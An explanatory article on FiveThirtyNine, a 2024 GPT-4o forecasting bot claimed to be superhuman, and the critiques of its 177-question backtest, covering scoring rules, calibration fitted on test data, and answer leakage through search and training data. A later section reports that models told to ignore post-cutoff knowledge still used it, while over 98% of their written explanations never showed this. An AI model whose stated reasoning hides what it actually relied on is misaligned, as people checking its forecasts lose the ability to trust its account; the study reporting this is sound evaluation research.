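# FiveThirtyNine: the 2024 claim of a superhuman AI forecaster and how it was tested

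## What FiveThirtyNine was and what its makers claimed

FiveThirtyNine was a forecasting bot that took a question about the future and returned a probability. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit that works on the risks of artificial intelligence, put it online in September 2024 as a free demonstration. The bot combined GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, with a web search and an elaborate prompt. A visitor could type in "Will China invade Taiwan by 2030?" and within seconds receive a percentage and the reasoning behind it. Its makers called it superhuman, but other people who work on forecasting disputed that within days.

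Long Phan, Andrew Zeng, Mantas Mazeika, Adam Khoja and Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, announced FiveThirtyNine in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, a post on the CAIS website. Stored copies give its date as 8 or 9 September 2024. A four-page technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, accompanied the post.

CAIS opened with a rebuttal of Nate Silver, the American election forecaster who founded the site FiveThirtyEight (hence the bot's name, one number higher). It wrote that Silver had recently put superhuman AI forecasting "15 or 20" years away. But in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him when an AI would be as good as one of Philip Tetlock's superforecasters, people with a measured record of forecasting far better than most. Silver's estimate was therefore for matching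 one very good human, a lower bar than the one CAIS described, which makes his view of AI more pessimistic than its paraphrase suggests. Cowen's own guess was three to four years, maybe two. Silver stood by his estimate a year later in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025), though by then Cowen remembered it as 10 to 15 years. A trend line in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (2026) puts parity at around November 2026, closer to Cowen's guess than to Silver's.

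### Crowds and the Brier score

CAIS measured its bot against Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for questions such as whether Israel will attack Iran before a certain date. Metaculus resolves each question once the answer is known and scores everyone who took part. It also combines all the forecasts on a question into a single figure, the Community Prediction, giving recent ones more weight. Most writers call this figure the Metaculus crowd.

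The usual yardstick for such forecasts is the Brier score. Take the probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who knew every answer would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

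Because errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates to 100% or hedges down to 60%, her expected score worsens to 0.20. But Brier scores can rank two forecasters only if both answered the same questions, because the best achievable score varies from question to question. CAIS also posted its announcement on LessWrong, a discussion forum, under the title *AI forecasting bots incoming*. A commenter on the forum contrasted coin flips with rolls of a twenty-sided die. The best possible forecast of a coin flip scores 0.25, while the best possible forecast of whether the die will land on one particular number, 5%, scores just under 0.05 on average and takes no more insight.

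The same arithmetic shows why a crowd usually beats its members. Suppose three people give 60%, 80% and 100% for an event that then happens. Their scores are 0.16, 0.04 and 0, which average about 0.067. Their average forecast, 80%, scores 0.04. With a plain average, the crowd's score always equals the members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts, so any disagreement makes the crowd's score better than that average. Metaculus weights its forecasts, so the equation is only a guide there. The crowd can still do worse than its best member, as it does here against the person who said 100%, but over hundreds of questions the lucky outlier is seldom the same person. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that everybody shares.

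Metaculus employs Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records, and they outperform the Metaculus crowd by a good margin. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), AI models that had almost caught up with the crowd by May 2026 were still far behind the professionals.

### Backtests and live tests

A live test records forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard, since an answer that does not yet exist cannot leak to the forecaster. But live tests are slow. Metaculus launched a live tournament for bots on 8 July 2024, with over 300 questions. Each stayed open for only 24 hours, yet according to Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* (2024), the organisers had to wait until October for the last outcomes,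 even though they had picked questions that would resolve within the quarter. A live test on invasions by 2030 would take until 2030, and developers replace their models much faster than that.

Most researchers run a backtest, which the makers of FiveThirtyNine called retrodiction. They choose a past date, restrict the forecaster to what was known by then, and ask about events between that date and the present. Because the outcomes are already known, researchers can score the forecasts immediately. A developer can rewrite a prompt and quickly see whether it helped, or run several new models on the same questions. Paleka and colleagues warn strongly about the method's risks but acknowledge that this kind of feedback is essential for rapid work.

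The Metaculus users made their forecasts without knowing what would happen, but the bot was tested after the events, so it had to be restricted to earlier information. That restriction can fail, because information about later events can reach a language model through its training data or the web pages it retrieves. To prevent this, CAIS relied on the stated end of GPT-4o's training data, October 2023, and on a search engine's date filter. Critics challenged both safeguards almost immediately.

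### From question to probability

Phan and colleagues illustrated the bot with the question of whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 US presidential election.

The prompt describes GPT-4o as an "AI that is superhuman at forecasting" and has it write search queries, which the program runs to gather news and opinion articles. GPT-4o then receives the question and the articles and writes out its reasoning. It first summarizes the key facts, using the articles and its knowledge from training. It then lists reasons why Trump might or might not win and weighs each by its strength and salience.

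GPT-4o next corrects for bias in news coverage, which favours negative and sensational events, such as threatened wars, and so can lead readers to overrate the chance of dramatic outcomes. It then weighs its considerations to reach a tentative probability, does a sanity check, adjusts the number if further reasoning calls for it, and gives a final figure, which was 52% for Trump.

According to FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024), the bot consisted of two GPT-4o prompts and a very basic search. CAIS did not fine-tune the model, or train it further, on forecasting questions, and suggested that doing so might make the bot far more accurate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), Scott Alexander called the bot a "heavily-modified copy of ChatGPT". This overstates the changes, since everything distinctive about the bot was in a prompt that any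 visitor could read by clicking a gear icon. Alexander's claim that its structure followed that of earlier forecasting bots is better supported. He also credited CAIS with being the first, as far as he knew, to make a forecaster of this quality free to the general public.

A LessWrong user asked the bot a trick question, whether two Californian teams would meet in the 2025 NBA finals, and posted the output. This was impossible because every Californian team plays in the Western Conference, whose winner faces the Eastern Conference winner in the finals. The bot cited the strength of the Western Conference as an obstacle for both teams. It weighed injuries against talent and leadership, applied its correction for press negativity (perhaps the articles "overemphasize the challenges"), and arrived at 15%. It had completed every step as designed, but the steps did not include checking whether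 the event was possible.

### The claim

Phan and colleagues claimed that FiveThirtyNine did better than experienced human forecasters and about as well as crowds of them, sometimes better. They based their headline claim on the comparison with crowds: "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine." Their evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, in which the bot and the crowd did about equally well. The post reports no separate test against individual forecasters, so the claim about them relies on the same comparison with the crowd.

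Much of the argument was about what "superhuman" means, so CAIS and FutureSearch could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about the claim. CAIS used the word for anything that beats nearly every individual, which a good crowd does. FutureSearch proposed a stricter definition, under which a superhuman forecaster consistently outperforms the crowd on a large number of randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform. A bot that only matched the crowd would then be human-level. FutureSearch builds forecasting systems and disclosed that a simple bot as good as CAIS described would make much of its work obsolete, but its definition doesn't depend on its motives.

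Hendrycks went further in the Twitter thread that launched the demo, which Marginal Revolution's *AI prediction markets* (2024) reproduced: "Consequently I think AI forecasters will soon automate most prediction markets." In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price works as a probability. The case for replacing these markets was mostly that the bot was faster and cheaper, by several orders of magnitude according to its makers. It answered in seconds, and nobody had to offer prize money to keep its forecasts current. The makers imagined such forecasts inside chatbots, beside social media posts and next to news stories, where a reader might see the odds that a governor would sign a bill.

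### What the makers conceded

The post also included a long paragraph of limitations, some of which seem at odds with its prediction about markets. The bot did poorly on very recent events and on questions close to resolution. GPT-4o's training had ended while Joe Biden was still running for re-election, so the bot assumed the wrong Democratic candidate unless its search found articles that corrected the error. At the time, according to Astral Codex Ten, the presidential contract on Polymarket, the biggest prediction market, had drawn $910 million in trades. The bot also missed anything absent from both its training data and the articles it found, and the makers gave the example of news that appeared only on X. Traders in a market can profit by acting on such news.

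FiveThirtyNine could not reject an invalid question and would give a forecast anyway. Its probabilities were "not always completely consistent", a flaw the makers said prediction markets share. One LessWrong user, who liked the bot, got answers from 10% to 78% by rewording basically the same question. CAIS had not tested it on financial markets and did not intend it for personal matters. The makers also warned that people tend to defer to a machine's number, and that forecasts can distract from unlikely disasters or help bring about what they predict.

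FiveThirtyNine's makers then narrowed the claim. By "superhuman" they meant about as accurate as the crowd, not better in every respect. Researchers similarly call image classifiers superhuman on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, even though doctored pictures can fool them. The comparison is fair, but the makers conceded a good deal by choosing it, because a classifier earns the label on one fixed benchmark and few people would infer that it will soon replace human sight.

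### Two versions, one of them louder

The LessWrong version of the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, is milder than the CAIS post. It introduces "an AI forecasting bot", while the CAIS post has "a superhuman AI forecasting bot". Its sentence about crowds also ends differently, saying that crowds are for the most part superhuman and FiveThirtyNine "is in a similar sense", with a pointer to the limitations further down. A copy on the Effective Altruism Forum has the same title and softer wording. CAIS toned down the label for an audience likely to object to it but kept the substance of the claim. Both versions rank the bot above experienced forecasters and level with crowds, cite the same 177 questions, and deny that AI forecasting is "overall subhuman".

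An early description of the test mentioned only the question about Israel and Iran, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether all 177 questions had been about an Israeli attack on Iran. The makers clarified this in later copies, which present the Israel and Iran question as an example.

The stronger version of the claim was the one that spread. FutureSearch reported that Hendrycks's thread passed half a million views within two days. Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog that Cowen co-writes, repeated Hendrycks's words without comment. The technology site The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts* repeated most of the limitations but said the bot surpassed groups of human forecasters, where CAIS had written "roughly the same". A week after the release, Alexander described the bot as purporting to be "superintelligent",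 a word CAIS had not used, and headed his item "Probably No Superintelligent Forecaster Yet".

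## The makers' test on 177 past questions

FiveThirtyNine's accuracy on the 177 questions was 87.7% ± 1.4, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. Phan and colleagues published those figures without defining accuracy, which usually means the share of questions on which a forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The crowd's figure fits that meaning, since 154 right answers out of 177 is 87.0%. The bot's figure comes to about 155 right answers, so on this reading the two were about one question apart.

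In the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong reader asked what accuracy meant here, and another guessed that it was the average probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% would then count as 80% if the event happened and 20% if it did not. The crowd's Brier score of 0.0952 makes this unlikely. For a well-calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time and so on, that average equals 1 minus twice the Brier score, which would be 81% here. The crowd could have reached 87% under this definition only by being badly overconfident.

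Accuracy measures only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, not how close its probability was to the outcome. Suppose nine out of ten events happen, and one forecaster gave each of them 90% while another gave each 55%. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.21. FutureSearch pointed out that accuracy, unlike the Brier score, is not a proper scoring rule, meaning it does not reward people for reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely can say 99% without lowering their expected accuracy. Accuracy can also be high without any skill when most questions resolve the same way. If 70% of the questions resolve No, a program that always answers 1% gets 70% of them right.

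The "± 1.4" probably describes how much the bot's score varied when the makers ran it repeatedly. It is too small to include the luck of which questions were in the test, which alone gives a score of 87.7% on 177 questions a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI forecasting bots incoming* complained that the makers had not provided even basic significance testing. A suitable test would use only the questions on which the bot's and the crowd's forecasts were on opposite sides of 50%. If there were 15 of these and the bot was right on 8, it would finish one question ahead, which would not be evidence of greater skill.

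The repeated runs also led to a misunderstanding. According to the technical report, the makers sampled five forecasts per question and averaged their metrics across them. Another commenter on the forum suspected that these were five human forecasts, which would have meant comparing the bot with a typical Metaculus user instead of the crowd. FutureSearch asserted this in the first version of its critique, on 12 September 2024. A reader objected that Metaculus supplies the crowd's forecast directly, so nobody would need to sample users, and FutureSearch withdrew the claim the same day.

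The five forecasts almost certainly came from the bot. The wording suggests that the makers averaged its five scores. If so, they were stricter with it than they needed to be, because averaging the five probabilities and then scoring the result would have given the bot some of the advantage that a crowd gets from disagreement among its members.

### The correction that put the bot ahead

The bot's original probabilities had a Brier score of 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The makers then applied Platt scaling, a correction fitted to past results that moves a forecaster's probabilities towards or away from 50%. This improved the bot's score to 0.0934, better than the crowd's. They did not apply the correction to the crowd's probabilities.

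Platt scaling works on the logarithm of the odds, called the logit:

logit(p′) = a · logit(p) + b, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original probability and p′ the corrected one. If a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%, which helps a forecaster who hedges too much. If a is between 0 and 1, they move towards 50%. The number b shifts every forecast towards Yes or No, which helps a forecaster who regularly expects too many or too few events to happen.

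If a = 1.5 and b = 0, the correction multiplies the logit by 1.5, which raises the odds to the power of 1.5. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, and 4 to the power of 1.5 is 8, so the new odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. A forecast of 20% drops to 11%, and 50% stays the same. No forecast crosses 50% when b = 0, so the correction can improve a Brier score without changing which answers count as right.

Platt scaling is a legitimate correction that many builders of forecasting bots use. A similar correction to bots' forecasts in later Metaculus tournaments lowered their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The corrected score is a fair estimate of how the bot would do on new questions if a and b were fitted to a separate, earlier set. Fitting them to the same 177 questions would mean that the makers used the answers to tune the forecasts that they then graded. Fitting two numbers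 to 177 questions cannot improve a bot's score by much, but this bot's lead was only 0.0018, so even a small improvement could account for it. The announcement does not mention the correction.

FutureSearch raised a different objection, asking whether the bot would still have beaten the crowd if the human forecasts had received the same post-processing. Such processing is practical, because Metaculus has described doing something similar with the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate separate from its Community Prediction. It gives more weight to users with better records and pushes the result away from 50% to compensate for systematic human biases.

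The makers' claim was about forecasting ability, so FutureSearch is right that the test should have corrected the crowd's forecasts as well as the bot's. The makers' comparison could still be useful to someone choosing between the bot and the Metaculus website, who would be comparing finished products. Correcting the crowd might also have changed little. If its forecasts were already well calibrated, the best values would be close to a = 1 and b = 0, which leave every probability unchanged.

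Both gaps are small. After the correction, the bot's lead of 0.0018 per question adds up to 0.32 points of squared error over the 177 questions, half the squared error of a single 80% forecast for something that doesn't happen. Before the correction, its deficit of 0.0047 adds up to 0.83, about the squared error of one such forecast at 91%. FutureSearch was therefore correct that the bot beat the crowd only after post-processing, but the uncorrected result still supports the makers' milder wording, "roughly the same", for these 177 questions.

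The result is much weaker evidence about other questions. FutureSearch cited *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), in which Danny Halawi and colleagues treated a Brier difference of 0.02 as large. If the squared errors of FiveThirtyNine and the crowd typically differed by about 0.15 on a question, the margin of error on their average difference over 177 questions would be about ±0.02. A bot that was worse than the crowd by 0.02 could therefore easily appear to tie with it in a test of this size.

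### Which questions, and who chose them

Phan and colleagues used only questions that had resolved after October 2023, the stated end of GPT-4o's training data. This ruled out most existing test sets, including one with thousands of questions that Hendrycks had helped create for this kind of backtest. But 177 was still a small number. When Halawi reran the bot in September 2024, he found 324 questions that had opened after November 2023.

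The makers explained little in their four-page technical report about how they chose the 177 questions. One criterion, a minimum of 20 human forecasters per question, came out in a comment thread on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions written by its users. Averaging 20 independent forecasts already removes most of their random error, though some readers thought 20 forecasters were too few. It would be a bigger problem if all 20 answered in the first week and never came back. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily would not help, because there would be none, and a bot reading months of later news would be compared with outdated human forecasts.

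The date of each forecast also matters, because a forecast made two days before a deadline is usually much easier than one made six months before. The announcement describes the articles the bot could read only as those "published before a certain date".

There is some evidence that the questions were easy. The human crowd in Halawi and colleagues' paper had a Brier score of 0.149, against 0.0952 for the crowd here. We can't tell which crowd was better because they answered different questions, but a difference that large suggests that FiveThirtyNine's makers used easier questions or took their forecasts later. Competent forecasters get similar scores on easy questions, so a tie is less impressive.

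This doesn't show that the makers picked questions to suit their bot, but they made these choices when the answers were already available, and outsiders could not see which alternatives they had tried. Metaculus recommended that month that platforms comparing track records ideally commit to a consistent framework in advance. Readers also asked for a breakdown by topic and a calibration curve, which would have shown where the bot gained and lost against the crowd. Another reader complained that the makers had not compared it with FutureSearch's bot, which he considered the strongest available, though someone else asked whether FutureSearch had any backtest results to compare. The makers deserve credit for releasing their code, which let critics rerun the bot and inspect its search.

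### How a resolved question can give away its answer

Choosing only resolved questions creates a problem even if nobody looks at the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so a researcher building a backtest in 2025 includes the question with the answer No. Had she still been alive in 2025, the researcher would have left the question out, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore answer No with certainty, without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

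The same thing happens with any question that can resolve early in only one direction. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve Yes as soon as a war begins but cannot resolve No until 2036, so if it appears in a backtest before then, the answer is Yes.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in another group's dataset. They did not measure the share for FiveThirtyNine's 177 questions. The one example the makers published, whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024, does not have this problem. Its deadline had passed by the time of the test, so the answer would have been known either way.

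A language model can exploit this only if it detects that it is in a backtest, and there is no sign that GPT-4o did so here. Platt scaling, however, can improve the bot's score without the model detecting anything. If a test set contains too many early Yes answers, or too many early Noes, and the makers fit a and b to that same set, b will partly adjust for the imbalance. The resulting improvement would disappear on live questions.

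Paleka and colleagues propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For a backtest in September 2024, that means dropping any question with a later deadline, even if it had already resolved. This would shrink a set that was already small at 177 questions.

### From matching the crowd to superhuman

The makers reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches one is superhuman too. FutureSearch's stricter definition requires a bot to consistently beat the crowd on a large random sample of questions. No score on this test could have met that definition, because the test was a single comparison on a set of questions the makers had filtered. The result was a virtual tie.

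Some of FutureSearch's readers thought its standard was unfairly high. They argued that matching the crowd should be enough, since the crowd forecasts better than almost any person. FutureSearch replied that a few especially keen and clever people forecast about as well as the crowd, so the standard should not be much lower. It added that the bots' makers, not FutureSearch, had chosen the crowd as the benchmark.

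Another reader raised a better objection to the makers' reasoning. The Metaculus crowd beats its individual members partly because it gives more weight to recent forecasts. For example, a user puts an event at 30% in January and never returns. By May, news has made the event very unlikely, other users have lowered the crowd's forecast to 5%, and a bot that reads May's articles gives 7%. The bot has matched the crowd and beaten the user, but mainly because it read newer articles. To show that the bot had better judgement, the makers would have needed to ask individual forecasters the same questions on the same day with the same articles.

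A bot can match the crowd and still forecast worse than a group of experts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best of them "ostensibly surpass the human crowd" on the Brier score but remain significantly worse than a group of experts. This doesn't refute the makers' claim on their own definition, which required the bot only to beat nearly all individuals.

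Astral Codex Ten complained that researchers in this field had "invented finicky definitions" of above-human performance that even mediocre AIs could meet. That criticism fits another paper that FutureSearch reviewed, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, better than it fits FiveThirtyNine. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The human crowd in that study scored 0.19, so by this rule it was equivalent to someone who answered 50% to all 31 questions, which would score 0.25. FiveThirtyNine's makers chose a much harder benchmark. FutureSearch accepted part of their claim. It was fairly confident that the bots of 2024 could outdo average or even experienced forecasters, but thought it very unlikely that any came close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users.

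Paleka and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the makers' comparison with ImageNet. ImageNet has its own biases, such as too many dog breeds, but what models learn from it carries over to other visual tasks. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence so far that doing well on a forecasting benchmark carries over in the same way.

Much of this argument took place on Manifold, under a market on whether anyone would find "substantive issues" with the CAIS claim before 2025. Hendrycks defended the label there and answered several other criticisms, and one of the report's authors said the team had been more careful about leakage than critics assumed. According to a LessWrong commenter, within days the market was very liquid by Manifold's standards and its traders were confident that the paper had flaws. Their confidence is weak evidence about the bot, since a serious gap in the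 paper could count as a substantive issue even if the bot forecast well. By then, several of the commenters were asking GPT-4o about events after October 2023 to see whether it already knew the outcomes.

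## How answers could have leaked into the test

Nobody has published a measurement of how much leakage changed FiveThirtyNine's score on the 177 questions, but critics found weaknesses in both the date filter and the training cut-off that the makers relied on. Later researchers measured leakage in similar systems, and their results differed widely.

### Pages edited after their stated date

The most concrete check came from a LessWrong commenter, who used the makers' own example of an Israeli attack on Iran. The commenter searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", limiting the results to pages from before 1 October 2023. The first result was dated 11 August 2022, but its text included updates from 19 April 2024. A bot that read the page would have learned about the events it was supposed to forecast. This was the first search the commenter tried, so they had not selected it for its result.

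Websites often update a page without changing its publication date, and a filter that relies on that date will let the new text through. So FiveThirtyNine's code also checked the page's meta tags, which are labels in the source code that readers don't normally see. The commenter found that it looked first for tags named "article:published_time", "datePublished", "date", "pubdate", "og:published_time" and "publishdate". These generally record when a page first appeared, not when someone last changed it. The page about Israel and Iran had a publication tag from August 2022, so the commenter concluded that its full text would have reached the bot.

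After a tip from a Manifold user, the commenter later read more of the code and conceded that it also checked for tags showing when a page was last updated. They still doubted that such tags were reliable. FutureSearch had a similar doubt, because the check seemed to depend on Google's indexing and on a script that looked for text formatted as a date.

Tags of this kind can be wrong. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. The paper also reports leaks in pages whose main text was old. For example, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles had a list of related stories beside it, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.

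Critics showed that FiveThirtyNine's date filter could fail on one of the test's topics, but they did not show that an edited page reached the bot during the test.

### What happened between Israel and Iran

Israel struck Iran in April 2024, although Phan and colleagues wrote that the Israeli attack "did not occur". Another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, closed its question *Before 1 October 2024, will the Israeli Defense Forces (IDF) execute a military strike...* with the answer Yes, dated 18 April. The Metaculus question, *Will Israel carry out a deadly attack within Iran before May 1, 2024?*, was narrower, and its answer was No. Phan and colleagues had the right answer to the Metaculus question but left out the word "deadly" when they described it.

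That word determines whether a leak would have helped. If the bot had received the makers' shortened version, news of the strike would have pushed it towards Yes, which the makers would have marked wrong. If it had received the original wording, news of a strike without deaths, with less than two weeks to go, would have pushed it towards No. Even then, it could have beaten the crowd only slightly, because the crowd's final forecast was 1%.

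The LessWrong check also probably used an earlier date limit than the makers did. A linked question, NMorrison's *US Iran War Before 2025?* (2024), opened on 13 April 2024, which suggests that the question about a deadly attack dates from around then. A later limit would not fix the date filter, because a page with a stated date of August 2022 would also pass a limit in April 2024.

### The makers' filter

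The makers replied that they had filtered out articles containing later information. Paleka and colleagues confirm that the system used what they call a simple heuristic to discard articles that obviously mentioned things from after the permitted date. If the filter worked as intended, it could well have caught the page with updates from 19 April 2024, so the LessWrong check doesn't prove that the bot would have read that page.

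A filter for obvious leaks would still miss some. Paleka and colleagues add that even a working filter can inflate the bot's score. Suppose a newspaper reports in March that a bill is almost certain to pass. The bill fails in May, and the newspaper adds a paragraph about the defeat to the same page. Someone forecasting in March would have read the original report and perhaps believed it. In a backtest, the filter removes the whole page because of the new paragraph, so the bot never sees the misleading report and appears more accurate than it would have been in March.

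The filter could also make the bot's forecasts worse by removing a page whose original version supported the correct answer. The articles that the filter removed determine which effect was larger. A fairer method would give the bot a saved copy of the page as it stood in March.

### Search rankings shaped by later events

The writer Gwern Branwen argued on LessWrong that even a page nobody has edited can leak information through its position in the search results. If Israel attacks Iran, for example, earlier articles that predicted an attack rise in the rankings, while articles that said it wouldn't happen sink or disappear from the web. A bot that searches after the attack will mostly find the articles that were right, even if all of them were published before it.

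A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI forecasting bots incoming* used the example of an Israeli invasion of Lebanon to explain how search rankings could leak answers. If the invasion took place, journalists covering it would link to older articles that had speculated about it. Search engines treat links as a sign of importance, so those articles would then rank higher than they did when they first appeared.

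Paleka and colleagues looked for signs of this effect. When they searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. Few people would have associated that date with American elections before 6 January 2021, when a mob stormed the US Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

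These examples are suggestive, but nobody can rerun Google as it was in 2018, and the institute might have ranked fairly high then anyway. Paleka and colleagues present such cases as strong hypotheses and distinguish them from pages that plainly contain later text. In FiveThirtyNine's case, the ranking problem is an untested argument, since nobody has compared the articles it found with those a search at the time would have found.

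It is also the hardest problem to fix. The makers' filter could not have helped, because the articles themselves contain nothing to detect. Using saved copies of old pages does not solve the problem either if a modern search engine chooses among them. FutureSearch later built a benchmark from pages saved before the outcomes but ranked them with live Google searches. El Lahib and colleagues report that FutureSearch acknowledged the possible bias. Paleka and colleagues suggest a simple search based on word counts, or one that uses only older models, though either might find much worse articles.

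### What GPT-4o already knew

GPT-4o's training data could also have included some of the outcomes. Halawi objected that the stated cut-off of October 2023 was wrong, because the model could identify Mike Johnson as Kevin McCarthy's successor as Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

This is weak evidence, because the House elected Johnson on 25 October 2023 and training data up to the end of October would include it. The example shows only that the makers could not safely have treated 1 October as the cut-off. Halawi added that Johnson's election was the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset. If that question was among the 177 in the test, the bot could have answered it from its training data, but it would not have been among them if the makers used only questions that resolved from November onwards.

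An event from November or later would be a better example. According to Astral Codex Ten, commenters including the AI researcher Neel Nanda found that the model seemed to know about an earthquake in November 2023. Nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but earthquakes are common, so this is convincing only if the model gave details it was unlikely to guess.

Paleka and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which took place in San Francisco on 15 November 2023. When they asked when the two had met that year, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then asked again with an added instruction saying that its knowledge ended in November 2023, and it gave the correct date and city, although the meeting was not public until 8 November.

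Paleka and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot confirm this was a leak. The press had already discussed a possible visit by Xi in October, and the model could have guessed the most likely date. The experiment does show that an initial denial is poor evidence that a model lacks the information, since a small change to the instructions produced a confident and correct answer.

Developers state a cut-off as a rough guide for users and don't guarantee it for researchers running backtests. It may cover only the main stage of training. Developers often train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, and those ratings can contain traces of later events. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cut-off and the first test question. For FiveThirtyNine, that would have meant dropping questions that resolved in late 2023, where any benefit from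 later training data was probably concentrated.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not an adequate substitute for such a gap. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models Metaculus questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before every model's cut-off and the rest after every cut-off. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups. It removed only 48% of the difference in performance, and 33% on politics and geopolitics.

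The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

The models' written reasoning almost never showed the problem. When they had to explain their forecasts, more than 98% of the explanations did not mention forbidden events. Reading FiveThirtyNine's explanations would therefore be a poor way to tell whether GPT-4o had used its memory. But the makers did not rely on an instruction to forget, so this result matters only for questions that resolved before GPT-4o's true cut-off.

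### Copying the crowd

A bot can also match human forecasters by copying them. Metaculus questions often stay open for months while users post forecasts and explain their reasoning. Paleka and colleagues point out that these posts can enter a model's training data or appear in its search results, so comparing the model with the crowd is partly circular. Human forecasters can often see the crowd's forecast too, but they have an incentive to improve on it.

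Finding a question's Metaculus page after the event would be leakage, because the page shows the outcome. Copying an old crowd forecast is not strictly leakage, because the forecast contains no information from the future, but it still weakens the claim that a bot could replace the crowd, since the bot would need a crowd to copy.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much human forecasts can help a language model. They gave questions from prediction markets to a model that could not search the web, and it had a Brier score of 0.116. When they also told it the market price, its score improved to 0.103, even though it still had no current news. It would have scored 0.096 by repeating the price.

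In their other experiments, Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction markets from the search results. FiveThirtyNine's makers don't mention doing this in their announcement. Their bot looked for news and opinion articles, which sometimes quote betting odds. It could therefore have picked up human forecasts even without visiting a forecasting site, though nobody has shown that it did.

### How much leakage could have mattered

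The two main measurements of leakage through search seem to conflict. El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and used Google's date filter to find pages from before each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model judge whether each one leaked. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date limit, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The rates for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%.

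Alur and colleagues estimated that only about 1.65% of their system's search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing every forecast that their automated check flagged changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. When they then set the forecast to 50% on every question with five or more flags, the score was still only 0.1166.

Much of the difference comes from whether they counted results or questions. A small share of leaky results can affect a large share of questions, because each question involves many results. If 1.65% of results leak independently and a bot reads 30 per question, it will find at least one leak on about 39% of questions. The methods also differed. Alur and colleagues used unnamed search providers and checked the snippets and cited passages, while El Lahib and colleagues fetched the pages themselves.

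El Lahib and colleagues name FiveThirtyNine among the systems that relied on date filters, but fewer answers probably leaked into its test than their headline figures suggest. Its makers ran the test within a year of the events, which left less time for websites to update their pages. El Lahib and colleagues found later information in 46% of pages when the date limit was in 2021 or 2022, but in only 27% when it was in 2025. A bot that reads a few articles is also less likely than a researcher who collects 100 to find one that reveals the answer.

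Finding such pages can greatly improve a bot's score. El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions for which they had found at least one page that revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it read only clean pages, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 0.108 when it read only pages that leaked major information or the answer itself. This comparison exaggerates the effect on an ordinary backtest, where most questions have no such page and a bot reads leaky and clean pages together.

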